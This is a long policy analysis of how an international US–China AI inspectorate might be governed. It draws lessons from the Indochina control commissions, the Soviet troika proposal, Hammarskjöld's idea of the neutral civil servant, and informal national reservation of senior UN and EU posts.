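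## A neutral chair between two sides: the supervisory commissions in Indochina

Adding a non-aligned member breaks ties like those in the Korean commission, because whichever side that member joins has a majority. It also gives both sides an obvious target, since a government that expects to lose a vote needs to change only that member's position.

A year after the Korean armistice, the Geneva conference that ended France's war in Indochina tried this design. It created an International Commission for Supervision and Control for each of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. India chaired all three, with Canada as the Western member and Poland as the communist one. The Vietnam commission is the best test of a neutral chair because it reported on serious violations in both 1962 and 1965, and India sided with a different member each time.

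### What took a majority and what needed unanimity

The Geneva agreement divided Vietnam, pending elections, between a communist North and a Western-backed South, and barred both from bringing in additional troops or weapons. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, provided that the commission would normally adopt recommendations by majority and that the chair's vote would be decisive if the votes were divided.

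Three members who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so India's casting vote as chair mattered only if someone abstained or the members backed three different proposals. India's influence came mostly from disagreement between Canada and Poland, which could have outvoted India if they had agreed.

The commission needed unanimity to propose changes to the agreement, to scale down its own work, or to decide on two kinds of violation that might restart the war. These were a refusal to move troops into the agreed zones and an incursion by one side's forces into the other's territory, waters or airspace. Canada or Poland could therefore block a decision on these violations. But neither could block a report, because when its members disagreed, the commission had to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the governments that had taken part in the conference. It also had to tell them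 whenever anyone hindered its work.

Each inspection team had equal numbers of officers from the three countries. Fourteen teams had fixed posts, and mobile teams could move freely along the borders, the coast and the demarcation line. Elsewhere, the mobile teams needed the consent of the army that controlled the area. The commission could open an investigation on its own initiative or at either side's request. If the officers on a team disagreed, the commission received each officer's conclusions.

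The commission had no means of enforcing its recommendations. At most, it could write to the conference's co-chairs, Britain and the Soviet Union, and urge them to act (Słowiak 2019, *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam*).

### How the casting vote worked at first

*Working with the Enemy* (Słowiak, 2015), a study of Polish and Canadian records, found that Canada and Poland both tried to win over India. Warsaw told its delegates not to antagonise the Indians and hoped that praising India's neutrality would draw them towards anti-American positions. The Canadians wanted the Indian delegate on their side, or at least beyond Polish influence.

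The first serious test concerned refugees. The agreement let civilians choose which half of Vietnam to live in, and the commission counted 892,876 people going south and 4,269 going north. Many of those leaving the North were Catholics, and local communist officials tried to stop them. When inspectors wanted to visit Catholic districts, the Polish members raised procedural objections to give the authorities time to prepare. The Canadians then appealed to the Indian representative. If he agreed that a team should leave quickly, the Poles generally gave way because they did not want to be seen opposing the majority.

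This is the best evidence for a neutral casting vote, since the vote got inspectors to places that one side wanted to hide. But it worked partly because both Vietnamese governments still cared about their reputations. Słowiak notes that in those years the mere presence of commission officials sometimes prevented violations. Both governments later increasingly ignored the commission, although its voting rules had not changed.

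The inspectors themselves were under pressure from home. Poland recalled some officers who had signed what an internal report called "politically incorrect reports", against precise instructions from their ambassador. These officers had apparently agreed with their Indian and Canadian colleagues about what they saw. In later years, according to Słowiak, Polish officers said they could not tell the origin of weapons found in stores belonging to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Canadian officers in the demilitarised zone said that jets heading north were too high to identify as American.

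Sherwood Lett, Canada's first commissioner, wrote that he could predict most Polish moves and worried more about the Indian attitude. Any government lobbying a three-member commission would probably also worry more about the neutral chair than about the opposing member.

### The 1962 report and the 1965 message

On 2 June 1962 the Vietnam commission sent a special report to the co-chairs. India and Canada supported it, and Poland dissented. India then wrote a refutation of the Polish dissent. The U.S. State Department published the refutation with the report and with letters in which the commission had complained to both Vietnamese sides about poor cooperation with inspections.

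The majority found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that North Vietnam had sent armed men and weapons into the South to support attacks on its government. It also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting increased American military aid. This summary comes from a British diplomatic note in Hansard's *HC Deb 29 June 1962 vol 661 cc171-4W* (1962), which treats the North's actions as the cause of the trouble and the South's breach as a response. The Soviet reply, in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 July 1962 vol 663 cc114-7W* (1962), blames American violations instead.

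Sending armed men across the demarcation line appears to be one of the violations that required a unanimous decision. If so, Poland could have blocked a decision, but under the rule on minority reports it could not keep the majority's findings from the other governments. The Soviet Union could not suppress them either. Britain proposed joint publication on 21 June, received no answer from Moscow, and published the report alone four days later.

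By early 1965, India had switched from siding with Canada to siding with Poland. The United States began air strikes on North Vietnam on 7 February. Six days later, India and Poland reported the strikes to the co-chairs in a special message and asked for an immediate appeal to all concerned to reduce tension. Canada attached a minority statement about the North's activities in the South.

Canada's foreign minister, Paul Martin, told a parliamentary committee in June 1965 that Canada did not dispute the majority's facts (quoted in Dai, 1966, *Canada's Role in the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam*). He objected that a message about the bombing alone would imply that nothing else had violated the agreement since 1962.

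### Evidence or foreign policy

In 1962 India supported a report that criticised both sides, and in 1965 it supported one that dealt only with the American bombing of North Vietnam. These votes are consistent on the facts, since North Vietnam was sending men and weapons south and the United States did bomb the North. But India had changed its mind about which facts belonged in a report.

William Thomas Delworth, a Canadian diplomat, thought the second vote showed India's real position. Canada's national archive later released his 1973 internal study of Canadian policy, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Introduction* to the published text. In the part published as University of Toronto Libraries' *Seaborn Third Mission*, Delworth calls the 1962 report "an aberration" for India and says that Indian obstruction in January 1965 almost led Canada to publish a draft legal report on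 northern subversion by itself. He was defending his own government's position, so his account of India's motives needs some caution. But his description of the dispute fits Martin's, and the air strikes did give India a reason to report quickly on one subject.

India's quarrel with China may have motivated its 1962 vote. Mieczysław Maneli, who became Poland's commissioner in 1963, later recalled that from 1961 or 1962 his Indian colleagues had judged everything in the commission through their hostility to China, which was backing North Vietnam. But if that hostility had determined India's votes, India should have become harder on North Vietnam after losing a border war to China in late 1962. Instead, it sided with Poland in 1965. The bombing may have alarmed India more than infiltration did, or India may have had other diplomatic reasons. The two votes alone are not enough to establish its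 motives.

Both sides accused India of bias. In a cable, Chodorek (1963), a Polish official in Hanoi, reported a North Vietnamese officer's complaint that the commission, through its Indian delegate, was acting under American orders. Fourteen months later, Canada was complaining about Indian obstruction in the North's favour. Complaints from both sides do not prove that India was fair, because a chair who favoured each side in turn would attract the same complaints.

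India's foreign policy probably influenced what India wanted to report and when, though it did not make the reports false. An AI commission could have the same problem. If the chair votes to announce an undeclared training run in the United States while a well-supported complaint about a Chinese site is still waiting for a vote, readers will get the wrong impression of who is keeping the agreement, even if every inspector's measurements are correct.

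### Seaborn, Maneli and their patrons

Blair Seaborn became Canada's commissioner in Vietnam in 1964. As a commissioner he could travel to Hanoi without attracting much attention, and the United States, which had no embassy there, asked Canada to let him carry messages. That June he told Premier Pham Van Dong that the United States would offer economic aid and diplomatic recognition if the North stopped trying to overthrow the southern government. He also warned of devastating bombing if it refused. He delivered another warning in August.

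Canada kept some control over this work. It insisted on studying the messages before Seaborn delivered them, and it softened the August message. But it also told the Americans about his travel plans well in advance, and at their request it postponed his November 1964 visit until December. Before that visit, an American official told Canada's ambassador in Washington that the United States was considering limited air strikes on the North if the Viet Cong carried out a major attack. Ottawa therefore knew in confidence about a possible violation of the agreement that its commissioner was supposed to help supervise.

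The December visit also worried Ottawa because the Americans were planning air attacks in Laos, and Seaborn would be in the North with the Indian and Polish commissioners. Canada asked Washington to postpone the attacks, but this proved impossible.

Martin's instructions to Seaborn in September 1964 damaged the commission's impartiality more directly. Martin told him to take every chance to build up a record of communist violations and to "mute but not disregard" pressure in the other direction, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Seaborn Final Mission and the End of Bacon*. ("Bacon" was the code name for Seaborn's missions to Hanoi.) Martin reasoned that the commission could say nothing new about American and South Vietnamese violations, whereas the North denied its own. That is a defensible way to choose what to investigate, but Poland could have used similar reasoning to concentrate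 on the Americans.

Canada also had its own reason to stay in the commission. According to a memorandum quoted in University of Toronto Libraries' *Repurposing the Commission*, Canada would face much greater pressure to contribute militarily to the war if it stopped taking an active part.

Maneli too could meet leaders in both halves of the country, and in 1963 he held talks with Ngo Dinh Nhu, the brother and chief adviser of South Vietnam's president, about a French idea for a neutral federation of North and South. But he also worked with the government he was supposed to supervise. In May 1963 he met North Vietnamese leaders and the Soviet ambassador in Hanoi. He reported to Warsaw that the need to keep to the principle of "not activating" the commission was acknowledged in the talks, though Poland might still raise points occasionally for tactical reasons (*Ciphergram No. 7237*, Wilson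 Center, 1963). In another cable two days later, Maneli (1963) passed on intelligence about the fighting in the South that he said had been specially gathered for the Poles.

Maneli's agreement to keep the commission inactive damaged its supervision more directly than Seaborn's messages did. The messages did not themselves stop an inspection, and a channel between enemies can be useful. But once North Vietnam knew that the Canadian commissioner also spoke for Washington, it had good reason to doubt a Canadian finding.

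Neither country had always behaved as its side's advocate. Maneli had been the Polish delegation's legal adviser in 1954 and 1955, and in a memoir written in exile he praised the Canadians of that period for condemning southern abuses without hesitation. Both countries became more partisan as the great powers became more involved in the war. The United States and China would be parties in an AI commission from the beginning, so their nominees might never have a similar period of relative freedom.

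### The 1973 commission without a neutral chair

In the early 1970s India upgraded its relations with North Vietnam but not with the South. South Vietnam responded by forcing the Indian delegation out, so the commission had to work from Hanoi and lost access to half the country it was supposed to inspect. Chairing the commission would have been easier to keep separate from conducting diplomacy if the chair had been an individual instead of a government.

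The Paris Agreement of January 1973, which was meant to end the American war in Vietnam, replaced the old body with an International Commission of Control and Supervision. Its members were two non-communist states, Canada and Indonesia, and two communist ones, Hungary and Poland, each with 290 staff. The commission had to act unanimously and had no neutral chair with a casting vote, so any one member could prevent a joint finding. This largely repeated the arrangement that had failed in Korea.

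The members soon disagreed about who was responsible for ceasefire violations, so Canada gave its own view to the press. This made information public, but Canada could not make it a finding of the commission. On 7 April anti-aircraft fire brought down a helicopter carrying an inspection team, killing observers from Canada, Indonesia and Hungary. In May Canada announced that it would leave because it had come to supervise a ceasefire but was observing a war. It left at the end of July, after six months, and Iran replaced it.

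The unanimity rule was only partly to blame. The *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (CVCE, 2001) left the armed forces of the two South Vietnamese parties in place, so opposing troops remained close together. A neutral chair would not have stopped them from fighting. But majority voting and a right to file minority reports would have let Canada present its evidence to other governments officially and rely less on the press.

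### A neutral chair for an AI commission

Suppose the United States and China each nominate one member of an AI commission and agree on an Indian or Singaporean chair. India has a border dispute with China and wants advanced American chips. Singapore depends on trade with both powers. Either country could supply an honest chair, but both powers would have ways to pressure the chair's government.

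The treaty should therefore appoint a named person who takes no instructions from any government and serves one fixed term. This would have prevented New Delhi from formally deciding how the chair voted on Vietnam. It would not stop Washington from threatening India's chip supply, or Beijing from offering India trade concessions, in the hope that the Indian government would influence an Indian chair. A further precaution is to draw the casting member by lot for each case from a panel of perhaps nine people from different countries. A power would then have to influence most of the panel to be confident of the result. But nine people will judge similar evidence less consistently than one.

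The chair should also have less freedom to choose what the commission reports. The treaty could require a vote on every complaint within 60 days and a regular report that covers both powers under the same headings. The commission could still send an urgent message about one violation, but it would have to attach a list of unresolved complaints against the other side. Canada's objection in 1965 would have been much weaker under this rule. A government might file dozens of weak complaints to make its rival look just as bad, so the commission should note on the list how much evidence supports each one.

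India did most of the administrative work in Indochina because it wanted the prestige and the other two members wanted smaller delegations. This was convenient, but the government with the deciding vote also ran much of the organisation as a result. An AI commission should have a separate secretariat, so that a power that wins over the chair does not also gain influence over travel, files and the drafting of reports.

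These measures help when the United States and China disagree. If they agree, they do not need to pressure the chair, because their nominees can outvote her. The table shows how this changes with more neutral members, assuming that everyone votes, a simple majority decides, and each power controls its own nominee.

| Neutral members | Votes needed for a majority | Neutrals one power needs if the other opposes it | Neutrals both powers need if they agree |
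|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 of 7 | 3 | 2 |

Five neutrals would protect the inspectorate much better than one, although the two powers would need to win over only two of them. The powers might also refuse to join a commission in which neutrals so clearly outnumber their nominees.

The most valuable protection for a single neutral chair against joint pressure would be the right to open an inspection and file a minority report without anyone else's vote. The Vietnam agreement provided for minority reports, but they went through two co-chairs, one from each side. That worked in 1962 because Britain, one of the co-chairs, wanted to publish. If the United States and China were the co-chairs and both wanted to suppress a dissent, it might never reach the other member states, so the chair of an AI commission should be able to send it directly to all of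 them.

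## One head, two heads or three

The commissions in Korea and Indochina divided power among governments. An inspectorate could also divide it at the top of the secretariat, among the people who sign its findings. Washington and Beijing might each trust a report more if one of its own nationals had approved it, but anyone whose approval is required can block the report.

### Who can stop a finding

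The simplest arrangement is one head from a third state, possibly with an American and a Chinese deputy. Alternatively, an American and a Chinese co-head could share the post, or they could form a three-person executive with someone from a third state. How easily anyone can suppress a finding depends less on the number of people at the top than on how many of them must approve its release. The table assumes that the inspectors have finished their work and only the top of the secretariat still has to release the finding.

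| Arrangement | Who can stop a finding | Can the American and Chinese officials stop it between them? |
|---|---|---|
| One head from a third state | The head | No such officials at the top |
| One head, two deputies who only advise | The head | No |
| One head, two deputies who must also sign | The head or either deputy | Yes, and either can do it alone |
| Two co-heads who must agree | Either co-head | Yes, and either can do it alone |
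| Two co-heads, either of whom may publish | Only both together | Yes |
| Three members who must be unanimous | Any one member | Yes, and either can do it alone |
| Three members, majority decides | Any two members | Yes |
| Three members, any of whom may publish | Only all three together | No |

A single head can withhold a finding without consulting anyone, so the inspectorate depends heavily on her character and on the rules that protect her. Adding heads reduces this dependence only if they can release findings as well as block them.

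### Khrushchev's case for three heads

In September 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and non-aligned states. The plan became known as the troika. The immediate cause was a crisis in the newly independent Congo, where the UN had sent troops that July. Khrushchev accused Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld of using the troops to help the colonial powers.

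He defended the plan on 3 October in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). His argument has five steps:

1. One man interprets and carries out everything that the General Assembly and the Security Council decide, so he has real power over disputes.
2. The world's states form three groups with different interests.
3. No individual can serve all three groups impartially, because each has its own idea of ethics and conscience.
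4. Choosing a better Secretary-General would therefore not prevent the same mistakes.
5. The UN should instead have three executives, one from each group, who carry out its decisions together.

Khrushchev applied this reasoning to his own side too, saying that the West would understandably have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country. On 24 September he had told the Egyptian leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that he was not attacking Hammarskjöld personally, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of the Conversation Between N.S. Khrushchev and G.A. Nasser* (1960). Nine days later he called on Hammarskjöld to resign, so he was also using the general argument against Hammarskjöld himself.

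Khrushchev expected critics to say that three heads would paralyse the UN. He answered that they would have to find decisions that took all three groups into account, and that a decision in the interest of only one group would fail anyway, because that group was no longer strong enough to impose it. He also praised the rule that the Security Council's five permanent members must agree. The speech did not explain how the three executives would vote, but if they had to be unanimous, a group that had lost a vote in the Assembly could still block the decision from being carried out. King Hussein of Jordan, who spoke next, called the Soviet proposals a thinly concealed effort to destroy the UN.

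Khrushchev's answer is reasonable for a military operation, which needs some cooperation from the powers it affects, but it does not work for a technical finding such as a chip count. Nobody has to impose a chip count by force, and other members can use an accurate one even if the accused government rejects it.

### Hammarskjöld's reply

Hammarskjöld answered on 30 May 1961 in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). He began with an interview in which, according to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, Khrushchev had said that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". Hammarskjöld's argument also has five steps:

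1. The UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and his staff to take instructions from any government, and it makes him alone responsible for their work.
2. Members often give him a vague task and then disagree about what it means. He must still carry it out, because their decision remains in force.
3. He can narrow his own discretion by following the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions, and by consulting governments with different political positions.
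4. Some personal judgment remains. He must then keep his sympathies from influencing what he does, as a judge must.
5. A person with strong convictions can therefore act neutrally, and a government's anger does not prove that he has failed to.

At a press conference two weeks later he accepted that in a deep sense no individual is neutral, but said that someone with integrity can still act neutrally. He therefore agreed with Khrushchev that officials have loyalties, but not that those loyalties must determine their decisions.

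The Congo was a hard case for Hammarskjöld's view. In July 1960 the Security Council told him to provide military assistance in consultation with the Congolese government. That government then split into rival authorities, each with supporters among UN members, and the resolution offered little guidance on which to consult. A judge usually has more detailed law to apply than he had, and often a higher court to correct mistakes.

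Hammarskjöld also said little about how a suspicious government could recognise neutral action. Even if Hammarskjöld was perfectly fair, Khrushchev was probably right that neither side would trust a Secretary-General from the other. Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who helped Hammarskjöld prepare the lecture, said it was partly a personal defence.

Others can recheck much of an inspectorate's evidence, so it can rely less on its head's integrity. American and Chinese laboratories could both reanalyse a data centre's power readings, but no laboratory could have established which Congolese authority was the legitimate government. The head's decisions about which sites to inspect, and when, leave more room for personal judgment. A government that distrusts the head therefore has more reason to want a say in those decisions than in how a measurement is worded.

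But distrust of a single head is a poor reason to appoint three. If no individual can be impartial, neither can any of the three executives, and their agreement shows only that all three groups can accept a decision. The American member may never accept an accurate finding about a secret American training run. The UN did not adopt the troika and still has one Secretary-General.

### American and Chinese deputies

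Having one American and one Chinese deputy would give both powers a place near the head without dividing her authority. The treaty would reserve the two posts openly, whereas great powers hold some senior UN posts only by custom.

Deputies who only advise could still be useful. They could examine the evidence before a finding went out, point out mistakes and assure their own governments that nobody had altered the data. But a deputy could also warn his or her government, which might then destroy records or threaten witnesses. The head should therefore show both deputies the draft only after inspectors have secured the evidence, and give them perhaps five days to comment in writing. If the deputies miss the deadline, the finding should go out without their comments.

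An earlier plan to put national officials at the top of an international body was more extreme. Hammarskjöld recounts that early proposals for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, included nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns serving the League's Council. Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, built an international staff instead.

In 1945 the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter rejected a proposal to appoint deputies the same way as the Secretary-General. Opponents argued that such deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them instead of to him. The danger is greater if the United States and China each choose a deputy, because each deputy would owe the job to a single government. To reduce this danger, the head could choose each deputy from three candidates nominated by that country, and the treaty could let her dismiss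 a deputy who leaked a draft. If the council elected the head and a first deputy together to guard against deadlock, the 1945 objection would also apply to that deputy, though less strongly than to a deputy chosen by one government.

Officials on loan from a government are especially exposed to pressure because their careers depend on returning to it. Hammarskjöld accepted a reasonable number of them in the UN secretariat but thought more than about a third would cause serious strains. An inspectorate could bar its deputies from government jobs for several years after they leave the inspectorate. This would not protect a deputy whose government detained her on a visit home, as China detained Meng Hongwei.

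The head also needs a third deputy, from neither the United States nor China, who can replace her at short notice. If the only deputies were American and Chinese, either power could object to the other's national taking over, and a sudden vacancy would start the fight over succession that the rules should prevent.

### Two keys for a training run

At working level, Scher and colleagues would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve training runs above 10^22 operations. That limit is low enough that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in around a week.

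The developer's country must first report the planned run and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the training code and data. At the data centre, the inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not take data or storage devices away. Each inspector can demand changes to the run before approving it.

A two-key system, in which both inspectors must approve a training run, suits this task because if they disagree, the run doesn't happen, which is the safer outcome. If a Chinese inspector notices a dangerous technique in an American run, nobody in Washington can overrule her. The American inspector has the same power in China. The inspector most likely to refuse a run represents the rival country, which has a strong reason to examine it closely.

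The rival also has a reason to refuse safe training runs. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's model for months while Chinese companies caught up. The draft's article on training sets no deadline and does not require reasons. Fear of retaliation would discourage this, but perhaps not equally on both sides. The United States has far more of the world's largest AI supercomputers and would probably request more approvals, so China might have more to gain if each side refused the other's runs.

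An inspectorate could require a written technical reason for each refusal and let independent specialists overrule the refusal after 30 days. The specialists might mistakenly let a dangerous run through, so they should overrule a refusal only if they find no serious basis for it.

A third inspector, from a middle power, would make it harder for the United States and China to approve each other's runs when both want to exceed a limit. But she too could delay a safe run, and the two countries might not admit her to their most sensitive sites.

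### Two keys for a report

If two co-heads must both sign a report, either one can block it and leave the other members uninformed. The co-head from the accused country has the strongest reason to do so. If inspectors find a secret training run in the United States, for example, the American co-head can block the finding even if the evidence is excellent.

The co-heads might also bargain without instructions from their governments. If the inspectors had a finding about each country, the American co-head could offer to leave the Chinese site out of the next report if the Chinese co-head left out the American one. Both could describe this as keeping the inspectorate united, and each would avoid trouble at home.

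Scher and colleagues' rules for challenge inspections, which investigate suspected secret sites, have the same problem. They require consensus on the two-member council, so either power could refuse an inspection on its own territory. A secret training run may therefore continue while the council disagrees, whereas the chips for a declared run stay idle while inspectors disagree. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a safer rule, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

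A report that both co-heads sign would be very hard for either government to dismiss. Requiring both signatures also protects better against false accusations, since a Chinese co-head acting alone could not publish a weak case against an American company. An inspectorate could keep much of this benefit by inviting both co-heads to sign but letting the report go out with only one signature.

### The UN scientific panel

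The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has two co-chairs, but the posts are not divided between the United States and China. The first draft of the panel's founding resolution, from March 2025, called for one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The current co-chairs fit this pattern. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines (Tanner and colleagues).

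The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States had requested the vote and opposed the appointments along with Paraguay. It called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China voted in favour. China's representative urged the panel to treat helping countries build their AI capacity as a core issue.

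The United States had no veto in the Assembly, and the panel presented its first report five months later. This is encouraging but limited evidence for an inspectorate, because the panel mainly reviews existing research and does not need American permission to enter a data centre. It also does not judge whether a particular state has broken an agreement, so its co-chairs have not had to decide whether to publish an accusation against one of their own governments.

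The Assembly voted on all 40 members together. Ukraine abstained because it had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Voting on a whole list prevents a government from blocking one honest expert, but it also makes it harder to exclude someone with a conflict of interest. An inspectorate could have an independent panel check each candidate for conflicts before the council voted on paired posts.

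Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. Co-heads should do the same before their first dispute, when neither knows whose country the rule will hurt.

Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 member states to review the experts' annual report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The Assembly instead created a panel of 40 individual experts. For an inspectorate, even a two-thirds vote should not be enough to change a measurement, because 27 governments can be wrong about a chip count or under pressure to change it. But the footnote is a useful model for co-heads, since it would let one of them object without stopping the report.

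### If either co-head may publish alone

Under the reverse rule, either co-head can release a finding, so both must agree to suppress it. This protects accurate findings much better when one power applies pressure, but it also makes false ones easier to publish.

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the American co-head would approve 30% of true findings against the United States and 1% of false ones, while the Chinese co-head would approve 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If they decide independently, the results are:

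| Finding against the United States | Published if both must sign | Published if either may publish |
|---|---|---|
| True | 29% | 97% |
| False | 0.2% | 21% |

A false finding could be very damaging if Beijing used it to justify leaving the agreement. The inspectorate could reduce this danger by letting a co-head publish only measurements that the inspection team had signed and a second laboratory had confirmed. The laboratory would need a deadline, so that nobody could suppress a finding by delaying the test. The other co-head would have perhaps seven days to write a reply, and the inspectorate would publish the finding and the reply together.

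When each power accuses the other, this rule could produce two competing series of reports, one by the American co-head about China and one by the Chinese co-head about the United States. Other governments might then treat both as propaganda. If both series had to use the same confirmed measurements, readers could at least see where the co-heads agreed on the facts and where they disagreed about their meaning.

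A co-head who published a finding against her own country would be especially convincing, but she would also face the greatest risk at home. The rule does not require her to take that risk when only one country is accused, because the other co-head can publish the finding. If both governments want a finding suppressed, at least one co-head would have to defy her own government to publish it.

A third member with the same right to publish would remove that requirement. She should come from neither country, and the other two should not be able to withhold evidence from her. The United States and China could still pressure her government, as rival states pressured India over Vietnam, but they would have to silence her as well as their own two members.

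## Senior posts informally reserved for great powers

Great powers can also divide a secretariat's senior posts among themselves without a written agreement. When a post below the head falls vacant, it goes to someone from the same country as the last holder, and after a few such appointments governments treat it as belonging to that country. Campaigners for fairer UN appointments call this ringfencing.

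A reserved post can matter more than the head's nationality, because the head of an inspectorate usually sees a finding when it is nearly finished. By then, the official who runs the division has decided which records to request, which analysts should read them and how the first draft describes them. A careful head will correct mistakes in the draft but may not notice omissions.

### Who holds which posts

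Under-secretaries-general run the UN's main departments. *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (Carver, 2023), a briefing for the working group Blue Smoke, lists the holders of several of these posts.

| UN department | Country | Held since | Holders in a row by May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and peacebuilding affairs | United States | 2007 | 3 |
| Peacekeeping | France | 1997 | 5 |
| Economic and social affairs | China | 2007 | 4 |
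| Humanitarian affairs | Britain | 2007 | 5 |

The four posts changed hands 13 times in these periods, and each time the new holder came from the same country as the last. Carver chose the posts as examples, so they do not show how common the custom is across the secretariat.

Rosemary DiCarlo, the third American in the political post, still held it when she briefed the Security Council on 30 November 2026, according to WAM's *UN warns of deteriorating situation in Gaza, West Bank* (2026). In May 2023, Jean-Pierre Lacroix ran peacekeeping and Li Junhua ran economic and social affairs. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) also describes counter-terrorism as a Russian monopoly. Secretary-General António Guterres created the counter-terrorism post, so the custom can spread to new offices.

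Kleine (2013), in *Trading Control*, a study of national influence inside international organisations, traces the UN custom to an informal Cold War agreement among the permanent members of the Security Council to ask for one assistant secretary-general each. Other governments later claimed senior posts of their own. Under a similar understanding, a European heads the International Monetary Fund and an American heads the World Bank. WTO members expect the United States and the European Union (EU) always to have a deputy director-general each.

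Carver reports that some permanent members have extracted promises of senior posts from candidates for Secretary-General in return for their support. A Secretary-General who wants a second term is vulnerable to the same demand. The deadlock over Guterres's successor may add to the pressure. In The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*, Shamala Kandiah Thompson of Security Council Report worries about what the delay means for assembling a team. A winner with only a few days to fill senior posts will find it easier to accept the names that governments offer.

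The voting rules in the two AI treaty drafts would give the United States and China different leverage to demand senior posts. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, each could demand posts in return for accepting a head. Under the September draft, neither country's support is essential, so promising the United States a post would secure only its own vote and those of any partners it could persuade.

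### The rule against national monopolies

The UN General Assembly has opposed the custom for decades. In 1980 it declared that no post should be the exclusive preserve of any member state. It went further in *Revitalization of the United Nations Secretariat* (1992), adopted without a vote, stating that as a general rule a senior official's successor should come from a different country, and that no state or group of states should have a monopoly on senior posts. Carver counts more than 15 resolutions against reserving posts this way since 1980.

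Secretaries-General have broken this rule at all 13 handovers counted above. Countries other than the permanent members have also benefited. Inter Press Service noted that one German had succeeded another as head of the UN's environment programme, and that one Japanese official had succeeded another in charge of disarmament.

The rule has failed mainly because nobody enforces it. The Assembly itself gave the Secretary-General discretion over the most senior appointments, and his lawyers once described that discretion in court as "vast". The states that want the posts can also veto his second term. In 2003, 2005 and 2007 the Assembly asked him to report on how he was applying the rule. It later dropped the request, and by 2021 it was merely welcoming his "ongoing efforts".

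The UN General Assembly's latest resolution on the subject, *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), cites the 1992 resolution without repeating its ban on monopolies, but asks for a public call for candidates before every senior appointment. Advertising a post may attract better candidates, but a Secretary-General can still choose the one a powerful government wants.

### What the nationalities of senior officials show

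Each year the UN's *Yearbook* names the holders of about 80 of the most senior posts in the Secretariat. From 1947 to 2007, small, rich democracies held the most of these posts relative to population, led by Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had about 0.1% of the world's people and 4.3% of the posts.

Americans held more than 30% of the senior posts in the UN's first years, but their share fell steadily until about 1980. China averaged only about 1% over the whole period, partly because the People's Republic did not take over China's seat until 1971.

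Diplomatic effort seems to help countries win senior posts. A country whose share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point typically gained 0.6 to 0.7 points in its share of senior posts, after allowing for factors such as wealth and military spending. But having more embassies may simply be a sign that a government cares about diplomacy, so opening more would not necessarily win it senior posts.

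The permanent members make up less than 3% of UN member states, but between 1995 and 2022 they received more than 20% of senior appointments, according to figures from New York University that Carver cites. The United States received 11% and Britain 5.3%.

These numbers are a poor guide to influence over any particular subject. Ten posts in conference services may be less useful to a government than one in the office that interests it most. An official's nationality also does not prove that they take instructions from their government.

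### Why states seek posts close to their own interests

Kleine uses the term national "chiefdom" for a division that unofficially belongs to one country, and explains it as the result of a trade between countries. For example, if Washington cared most about who reads an inspectorate's chip records, and Beijing about how much notice its data centres get before a visit, each could support the other on the matter it cared about less. But such a deal is hard to enforce, because one side may get its benefit first and a new government there may then break the promise.

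If each power's national runs the division that matters most to it, neither has to rely on a promise. A new American government that wanted to shorten the notice given before inspections of Chinese sites would need the agreement of the Chinese official in charge of inspection planning. Kleine therefore expects posts to go to the states with the strongest interest in them, which often have the most to gain from distorting the work.

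Her main evidence comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Each member state nominates a commissioner, and the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Yet in 1967 officials at the German economics ministry observed that other countries made better use of "their" commissioners, and urged Germany to do the same. Commissioners' private offices, mostly staffed by compatriots, grew from an average of four members in the late 1960s to 14 by the mid-1970s. Governments used these offices to object to proposals that officials were still drafting.

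Kleine also draws on Arndt Wonka's research on how commissioners have been appointed since 1958. Germany and Britain, which paid more into the EU budget than they got back, dominated the budget department. Countries bordering a state that wanted to join the EU always held the enlargement department. Governments usually preferred politicians from their own party to specialists, so expertise does not explain the pattern well.

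Robert Thomson examined 70 legislative proposals from 1996 to 2000 and found that the Commission's position tended to be closer to the position of the responsible commissioner's home country than to those of other member states. This is the most direct evidence that nationality affects the work, though it concerns policy proposals rather than inspection findings. Counting chips leaves less room for opinion than setting a farm subsidy, but there is still plenty of room for it in choosing which chips to count.

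The evidence for the trade itself is weaker. Powerful states may simply take the posts they want, and Kleine accepts that both explanations can be true. She discusses the UN only briefly and does not show that each permanent member holds the department it values most.

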